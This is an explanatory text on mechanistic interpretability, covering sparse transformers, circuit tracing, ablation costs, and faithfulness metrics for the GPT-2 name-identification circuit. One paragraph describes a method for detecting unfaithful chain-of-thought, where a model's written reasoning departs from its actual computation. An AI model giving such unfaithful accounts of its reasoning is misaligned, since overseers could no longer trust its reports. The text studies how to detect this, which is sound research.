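An explainable boosting machine makes a forest readable by restricting its trees before training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did something similar for transformers in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

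The models were trained on Python code and tested on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

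One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
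3. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

The parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in total to the rest of the network. On all 20 tasks, the circuits worked with the rest of the network held fixed, and deleting them from the full model severely damaged its performance.

A circuit for closing lists allowed a harder test. The model has to write one bracket after a simple list and two after a list inside a list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among ten tokens average 0.2 and one averages 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two among 40 average only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly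 predicting a new failure is much better evidence for an explanation than fitting the examples used to find it.

The list circuit is also less tidy than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts still involve several components that also do other work, so forcing most weights to zero reduces polysemanticity but doesn't eliminate it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far higher share than in ordinary models.

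Some explainable boosting machines lose very little accuracy by being readable, but a sparse transformer needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, a model with sparser weights is worse at predicting code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its circuits, but Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones.

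A sparse model might instead help explain an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and sent the change across the bridge to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The same method had a weaker effect on a task about when a line of code should end in a colon. These tests show that the two models share some signals, but not that they use the same circuits.

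Gao and colleagues picked three small circuits that looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day to understand.

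## What does it cost to trace a network's components?

Gao and colleagues needed about a day per circuit in small models they had trained to be readable. In an ordinary model, just testing the parts takes a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 458,752 MLP neurons. If a computer can run the model on a short prompt 100 times a second, ablating each neuron once to see how the next token changes takes about 76 minutes.

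Removing neurons one at a time is computationally feasible, but it misses backups. If either of two neurons can produce the answer alone, removing only one doesn't change the answer, just as removing one tree doesn't change the outcome of an 80-to-20 vote. Both neurons therefore score zero. To find the pair, a researcher has to remove both in the same run.

| Neurons removed together | Runs needed | Time at 100 runs a second |
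|---|---|---|
| 1 | 458,752 | 76 minutes |
| 2 | 105 billion | 33 years |
| 3 | 16 quadrillion | 5.1 million years |

A thousand computers could test every pair of neurons in 12 days, but testing every triple would take them 5,100 years. These times assume a single prompt, with each neuron switched off at every token at once. Testing each neuron separately at each of 50 tokens would take 64 hours instead of 76 minutes.

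### Estimating every ablation at once

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with a gradient. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, and then on a second prompt that supplies replacement activations. A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, gives the slope of the output $y$ with respect to every neuron's activation. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ on the first prompt and $a_i^*$ on the second, the estimated effect of swapping it is

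$$\Delta_i \approx (a_i^* - a_i)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four forward passes instead of 458,752.

The estimate assumes the slope is constant between $a_i$ and $a_i^*$. Suppose the output is ReLU($a$ − 2) and $a$ is 3, so the output is 1. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 1, but the slope at 3 is 1, so the estimate is a drop of 3. Now suppose $a$ is 1 and its replacement is 5. The output rises from 0 to 3, but the slope at 1 is zero, so the estimate is no change. Overestimating a neuron's effect leads to one unnecessary check, but missing a neuron is worse because the researcher has no reason to check it.

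Averaging the slope over several points improves the estimate. Between 3 and 0, the slopes at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is ⅓, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives the correct drop of 1. In a real network, though, the researcher has to move many neurons together to limit the computation, so the result is still approximate.

Gradients don't reveal backups either. If the output is $a + b$ capped at 1, and both neurons are at 1, small changes in either have no effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, although removing both neurons would lower the output to zero.

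A sensible compromise is to use gradients to make a shortlist of neurons and then ablate those. Testing 1,000 neurons one at a time takes ten seconds, and testing every pair of them takes 83 minutes. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticise automated methods for relying on either slow searches or inaccurate approximations. They instead treat choosing which connections to keep as a single optimisation problem.

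### A 70-billion-parameter model in 2023

Early work on circuits used small models, and it was unclear whether the methods would work on large ones. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used them to study how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with 7 billion parameters did little better than guessing.

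Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP layer, which makes 5,200 components if each MLP layer counts as one. Every component adds its output to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues held a rescaling step fixed, so that the scores for the four letters are a weighted sum of the final stream. One run therefore gives the direct effect of all 5,200 components on the answer. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects.

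Only those 45 components needed separate patching runs. One attention head mattered far more than its direct effect suggested, because it passes information about the right answer to other heads. When the researchers copied the activations of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer.

Working out what the components did was harder. Some heads attend to the correct letter and copy it to the output. The researchers could compress the signals that direct this attention into three dimensions without hurting performance, and they guessed that the signals represented "the Nth item in a list". But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed signals recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

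The description was therefore only partly right, and it covered only the last stage of the process, leaving largely unexplored how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct. The computations scaled to 70 billion parameters without much trouble, but Lieberum and colleagues called the manual work "very labor intensive" and recommended automating it.

### Circuit tracing, step by step

Anthropic automated much of the search two years later. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG".

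1. *Build a replacement model.* A cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones.
2. *Add error terms.* For the chosen prompt, the researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The output now matches the original exactly, but only because the error terms fill the gaps.
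3. *Draw the attribution graph.* Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has strength $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activation of $s$ times a weight. If $s$ has activation 2 and the weight is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the input of $t$. The contributions add up to the whole input.
4. *Prune.* An algorithm keeps the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output, including influence through other nodes.
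5. *Group by hand.* Three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. For this prompt, all that matters is that the word starts with D, so the researchers treat the three as one unit.
6. *Check by intervention.* The researchers reverse the sign of a group's activations in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. Suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened the features that promote "DA", as the graph predicted.

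Drawing the graph takes roughly one backward pass for each active feature. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, averages 235 active features per token, so a 50-token prompt needs about 12,000 passes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so pruning is essential. The table shows the effect of pruning on the graph for another acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features in the graph, rather than from error terms or deleted nodes.

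| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections after pruning. Cross-layer transcoders make the graphs shorter. On a prompt about Copenhagen, using an ordinary transcoder for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features passing the signal along. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is faster to read, but if the original model does build up the signal in steps, the graph leaves those steps out.

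### How often tracing works

Without the error terms, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with high confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger reconstruction error, 21.7% compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

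In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku and got "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that each prompt takes a few hours of human work, even when it is only tens of words long. If every attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, each satisfying explanation takes about twelve hours of work.

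Many of the failures involve attention. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the letter B reaching the output but not how the model identified 1945 as the answer. In this respect the newer method explains less than the Chinchilla study, which examined the attention that selects the letter.

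In July 2025 Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to the graphs. This makes the graphs more complete, but they take more computation to build because attention depends on pairs of features. With 235 active features at each of two tokens, there are up to 55,225 pairs.

Tracing can also fail on unusual text. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals, for password-stealing software. The researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request because almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

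### The price of a dictionary

Drawing the first graph requires a trained transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate how many hours on Nvidia's H100 chip it would take to train one for each of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so their estimates also imply the transcoders' sizes. The last column assumes two bytes per parameter.

| Model | Features | Training tokens | H100 hours | Implied parameters | Storage |
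|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 | 63 billion | 127 GB |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 | 380 billion | 770 GB |

The transcoder for the larger model has about 40 times as many parameters as the model, because each feature has a separate set of output weights for every layer it writes to. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, training the transcoder would cost about $11,500.

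The training data take up even more space. Anthropic saves the activations from every layer before training. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and a residual stream of 3,584 numbers, so the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers come to about 600 kilobytes per token, or 1.8 petabytes for three billion tokens.

This work only has to be done once, and researchers can share the result. In May 2025 Anthropic released free tools for drawing attribution graphs of open models. Researchers can also skip the transcoder and draw the graph with the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues got worse results that way, but they expected such graphs to give useful insights too. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in modern models are readable, avoiding the extra work may be worth the worse results.

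### Finding the smallest circuit

Faster chips and better software won't remove every obstacle. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many basic circuit-finding queries are intractable in the worst case, even for simple networks and approximate answers. The proofs rest on standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

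A small network shows why finding the smallest circuit is hard. Its first layer has one neuron for each translator in an office. Its second has one neuron for each language, which is active if any active translator speaks that language. The output neuron fires only if every language neuron is active. When an input activates all the translators, the smallest circuit that still makes the output fire contains every language neuron and the fewest translators who together speak all the languages. Finding those translators is an NP-hard problem called set cover, so a fast way to find the smallest circuit would also solve set cover quickly.

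This is the problem for one input. If the circuit has to match the network on every input, even checking a proposed circuit can be hard, because a network can encode the same logic puzzles that a forest can.

The problem is easier if the circuit only has to be quasi-minimal. Adolfi and colleagues use this term for a circuit that preserves the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. The search for one starts by putting the neurons in any order and switching off the first half. If the output stays the same, the next run switches off more neurons, and if it changes, the next run switches off fewer. Halving the range each time leads to a point where removing one more neuron changes the output. For Llama's 458,752 neurons, this takes about 19 runs, or a fifth of a second. But the circuit might contain 400,000 neurons, and only one of them is guaranteed to be necessary.

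A more useful target is a circuit that stops working if any single neuron is removed. A program can try removing each neuron in turn, and a full pass takes 76 minutes. For sufficient reasons for a forest's decision, one pass is enough. In a network, removing one neuron can make another unnecessary, so the program has to repeat the process until it can't remove any more. In the worst case, this takes about as many runs as testing every pair of neurons, or 33 years.

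Trained networks may be much easier to analyze than the worst case, as many real forests are. But researchers who look for circuits in language models mostly rely on heuristics, which can find a small circuit without showing that no smaller one exists.

### What agents have made cheaper

Describing individual components used to take people a lot of time, but AI agents can now do much of this work. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human labels more reliable. A year later, Tigges and colleagues had agents describe the components.

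If a person needed ten minutes to study a neuron, studying every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take 76,000 hours, or about 38 working years. If an agent could study a neuron for ten cents, the whole model would cost about $46,000, and many agents could work at once. The ten-cent figure is an assumption, but a large laboratory could easily afford even a dollar per neuron.

Agents can also run checks that people rarely have time for, such as testing a feature's label on thousands of new inputs. Ameisen and colleagues labelled some of Haiku's arithmetic features from examples of text, then tested those labels on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Several were wrong. One feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers probably make more of these mistakes with subjects vaguer than arithmetic.

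The connections between components are a bigger problem because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, while the number of descriptions grows only in proportion to it. Examining every pair of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B at ten cents per pair would cost $10.5 billion. Agents therefore still need gradients or pruning to choose which pairs to examine, and they will miss any connections those methods miss.

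Grouping was also hard to automate in 2025. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms, but none produced all the groupings they needed, because the right grouping depends on the question. More capable agents may do better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats automation as one of the main directions but still lists scalability among the open problems.

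### One token at a time

An attribution graph explains why a model produced a single token, and the causes can lie well before that token. When Haiku wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", the graph for that word led back to "rabbit" features active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning in about half the poems they studied. Explaining the other words in the line requires a separate graph for each.

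Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At one graph per token and three hours per graph, a 5,000-token response would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven working years. With 235 active features per token, the response would contain about 1.2 million active features and up to 700 billion connections between them. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that tracing responses of this length would require both a better method and better ways to interpret its results, perhaps with help from AI.

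Most of those tokens probably don't need a graph, since many are almost certain given the words before them. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* to check whether a model's written reasoning reflects its internal computation. In each sentence, they discard the tokens the model was most certain about. They replace each remaining token with another, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. They then trace a circuit using only the few tokens whose replacement had the largest effect.

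This shortcut reduced the computation needed to build circuits, and Shen and colleagues report better detection of unfaithful reasoning than earlier methods on four datasets. But it can miss influences from the tokens it leaves out. The method also avoids human work because nobody reads the circuits. A second neural network compresses each circuit into a list of numbers, which the method compares with similar lists for the written sentences. It then produces a score for how far the two differ. A person could use this score to choose which responses to investigate, but not to learn what the model was computing.

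## Does a circuit that reproduces a behaviour explain it?

GPT-2 small usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and described a circuit that performs it using 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The example has since become a standard test case for methods of finding and judging circuits.

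The heads follow a simple rule: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Seven groups share the work:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads' marks |
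| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are off |

The circuit contains no MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left them all running, and the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The circuit therefore explains how the heads move names, but not what the MLP layers contribute.

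### Three tests of a circuit

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If one token's logit is higher than another's by $d$, that token is $e^d$ times as likely as the other. Let $F$ be the average difference between the right name's logit and the wrong name's. For the full model, $M$, $F$ is 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. For a circuit, $C$, we measure $F$ with only the circuit's heads running normally.

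Wang and colleagues proposed three tests:

- *Faithfulness*: the circuit should do the task about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
- *Completeness*: the two should stay alike when they lose the same heads, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ should be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit.
- *Minimality*: every head should matter. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

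A model with two components, A and B, shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose each component can produce the right answer alone, and the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

| Removed | Full model | Circuit containing only A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Removing either component alone has no effect on the model. The circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, but it fails the completeness test because without A, the model still scores 1 and the circuit scores 0. The circuit containing both components passes the completeness test. It also passes the minimality test, because once B is gone, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0. That is why the test allows the researcher to remove other heads first.

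The 26-head circuit has a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it reproduces 87% of the model's lead. Its heads also pass the minimality test, though some only narrowly. The largest effects range from about 0.04 for two of the backup heads to 1.30 for a duplicate token head.

Completeness was harder to establish. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole groups. But when they added heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible, they found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

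A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only about 0.1. Judged by that gap alone, it is better than the full 26-head circuit. One reason is that omissions can cancel out. The negative name movers reduce the lead, and removing them from the full circuit raises it to 4.07, above the model's own. Removing whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

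### What replaces the rest of the network

To run a circuit alone, a researcher has to replace the outputs of all the other components with something. Suppose an attention head outputs 11 when the answer is the first of two names and 9 when it is the second, and later layers rely on a number near 10. Replacing the output with zero removes the signal about the name, but also the 10 that later layers need. Replacing it with its average, 10, removes only the signal. Replacing it with the head's output on another prompt, 9 or 11, gives later layers a realistic value, but that value may indicate the wrong name.

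Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with the same structure but three different names. These averages still indicate that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. If they had used zeros, the circuit would also need whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task.

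Small changes to the faithfulness test changed the same circuit's score. Replacing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing heads at every position in the sentence.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the 26-head circuit on a scale where 0 is a model with every head replaced and 1 is the full model. The circuit scores 0.956 when the other heads are replaced with averages, 0.644 with activations from other prompts, and 0.906 with constants trained to make the circuit's output match the model's.

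The choice of replacement activations also affects the baseline accuracy. In a task about which of three sports an athlete plays, replacing all of the model's activations with averages gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Miller and colleagues found that replacing them with activations from prompts about other athletes gives 0%, because those athletes always played a different sport.

The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.3. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 1.75 / 2.05 = 85%, while averaging the percentages for the two sentences, 80% and 300%, gives 190%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that scores on individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

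A score of 87% therefore means only that, on sentences built from Wang and colleagues' 15 templates, these 26 heads produce 87% of the model's average lead for the right name when all MLP layers are running and averages replace the other heads' outputs. It doesn't follow that the model needs these heads, that no other heads contribute, or that the circuit and the model agree on any particular sentence.

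### When other components compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the model's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the right name, and the researchers called the eight most important of these backup name movers. They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours redundancy.

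McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

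Part of this came from later attention layers that increased their support for the answer, as backup heads do. The rest came from MLP layers that normally push the leading answer down and now did so less. Suppose an attention layer adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the attention layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The ablation therefore understates the attention layer's importance, even though no other layer has taken over its function.

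*Self-repair* is the general name for such compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

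Some self-repair results from the way a transformer rescales its residual stream. Before producing logits, the transformer divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything else. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the removed head supplied 0.5 of it, and the rest grows by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this effect, a figure they consider rough.

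They also doubt that the backup heads exist mainly as backups. On more varied text, these heads sometimes copy names while the name movers are working normally. The backup heads may respond to the same signal as the name movers, which have already dealt with it in Wang and colleagues' sentences. The label "backup" would then describe only what the heads do in those sentences.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added to the residual stream, even when nothing has been removed. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes supplied part of what was missing. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so studies of its circuits may make ablation look more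 reliable than it is in newer models.

Ablation is still useful despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so ablation should still reveal the main ones. Mistakes are more likely for borderline components.

### Do circuits reproduce the model's mistakes?

A circuit can match a model's average score by being good at the task, even if it works differently from the model. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested each circuit on sentences the model gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 new test sentences, and they ran each circuit on all 884 and on 10,000 sentences the model got right.

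They compared the 26-head circuit with circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much. EAP-IG ranks connections using gradients averaged over several points. Edge Pruning is the optimisation method from Bhaskar and colleagues. They set up all three to match the model's output probabilities, even when the model was wrong. The results below use averages for everything outside the circuit.

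| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads, found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuits gave the right name on most of the sentences that the model got wrong. This barely affects the overall rate of agreement because the model's errors are rare. A program that always gave the right name would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of the sentences, slightly more often than the 26-head circuit does.

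The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested science questions and subtraction with Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. On one set of science questions, 38% of the examples used to find Gemma's circuit were errors. Yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

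Wrong answers also tend to win by small margins, so any small disturbance can flip them. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had given by similar margins. This greatly reduced some of the gaps on science questions, but the gap for the 26-head circuit barely changed, with agreement of 94.9% on right answers and 14.8% on wrong ones.

In one exception, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers on a task about completing the documentation of Python functions. Giving errors more weight during the search helped only partly. For ACDC on the name task, it raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

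Zhang and colleagues then used an algorithm to look for what the 26-head circuit was missing. It added 63 parts, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, these additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name raised it to 20.4%, with the same drop in agreement on right answers.

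In one error, the model completed "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". The added parts carry information about the object to the S-inhibition heads, which then fail to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and colleagues replaced the object information inside the extended circuit with information taken from the same sentence but with "a snack" as the object. This corrected 107 of the 137 errors that the extended circuit reproduced and the original did not. The three-step rule leaves out the object, so the original circuit shows how the model usually succeeds but omits a cause of its failures.

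### Can the score prefer the worse circuit?

Researchers also use faithfulness to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an October study by much the same team, tested whether faithfulness identifies the better of two circuits of equal size.

Geng and colleagues used 14 tasks. Four came from earlier circuit studies of trained language models: choosing the right name, completing a span of years with a later year, documenting Python functions, and forming acronyms. The other ten came from InterpBench, a collection of small models with known mechanisms built in. For each task, they took a reference circuit and replaced some of its components with others, from a single component up to 75% of them.

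They measured each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. They measured its agreement by how often it gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts, except in the years task, where they counted valid answers instead. A *misranking* occurred when, of two circuits, the one with higher faithfulness had lower agreement.

The table shows how often this happened when they compared the altered circuits with each other. The numbers in brackets are the average loss of agreement, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair.

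| Task | Activations from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Years | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On the years task, faithfulness was no better than chance when activations were replaced with zeros. In one of the InterpBench models, using zeros led to misranking in 72% of comparisons with the known mechanism, with an average loss of 61 points.

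Automated searches produced similar problems. Geng and colleagues ran four methods 30 times on each task. With activations from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs in the wrong order on the four language model tasks, depending on the method. But the average loss was only one or two points. On the name task, each circuit's agreement is measured on 300 answers, so a one-point difference is three answers, and chance probably explains many of the small reversals.

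The larger losses with averages and zeros are harder to dismiss, but they need careful reading. Geng and colleagues always measured agreement by replacing the missing components with activations from other prompts. So with zeros, they were comparing the results of two different ablations, which Miller and colleagues had already shown can disagree. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement doesn't directly measure whether a circuit has the right mechanism.

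They suggest that the replaced signals disturb the circuit's remaining components, and that circuits that happen to tolerate the disturbance score higher on faithfulness. They tested this by restoring some of the full model's original signals for 100 pairs that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher on both sets. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, so the result shows that these signals can cause a misranking, but not that restoring typical signals would fix one.

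### Evidence that circuits can be right

The best check on a circuit-finding method is a model whose mechanism the researcher already knows. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, produces such models by compiling short programs into the weights of small transformers. In an earlier study, three automated methods had failed to recover the full circuits of two Tracr models. Miller and colleagues found that the reference circuits were at fault, because they listed the connections needed when zeros replace everything else, while the methods used activations from other prompts instead of zeros.

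One of the models outputs the share of letters so far that are x's. One connection carries only the position of each letter, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing its activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros removes information the model uses. When Miller and colleagues corrected the answer key and had all three methods score connections instead of whole components, the methods recovered both circuits perfectly.

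The built-in mechanisms of the ten InterpBench models also did well in Geng and colleagues' tests, matching the full models' answers 97–100% of the time. But the circuits that EAP-IG found matched those answers at least as often, so even perfect agreement may not identify the real mechanism.

The name circuit has also passed tests that left the rest of the model running. Wang and colleagues thought the S-inhibition heads told the name movers which name to avoid and where it had first appeared. They replaced these four heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the other name:

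| Signals reversed | Lead of the right name |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3.55 |
| Name only | 1.77 |
| Position only | −0.99 |
| Both | −3.16 |

Reversing both signals made the model favour the wrong name almost as strongly as it had favoured the right one. This is better evidence for the heads' role than a high faithfulness score, because it shows that changing their signals changes the answer in the expected direction.

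Another test changed only the text. If the model rejects names that appear twice, it should make more mistakes when both names do. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives away the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit didn't cover.

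## Can different decompositions fit the same model?

When components A and B can each produce the right answer alone, a circuit with only A and a circuit with only B are both perfectly faithful, although they share no parts. A researcher who found one would see no sign of the other.

An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard of validity for the behaviour being explained. The term comes from statistics, where it describes parameters that data can determine. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies it to interpretability. The functional decomposition of a forest is identifiable as long as every combination of inputs can occur.

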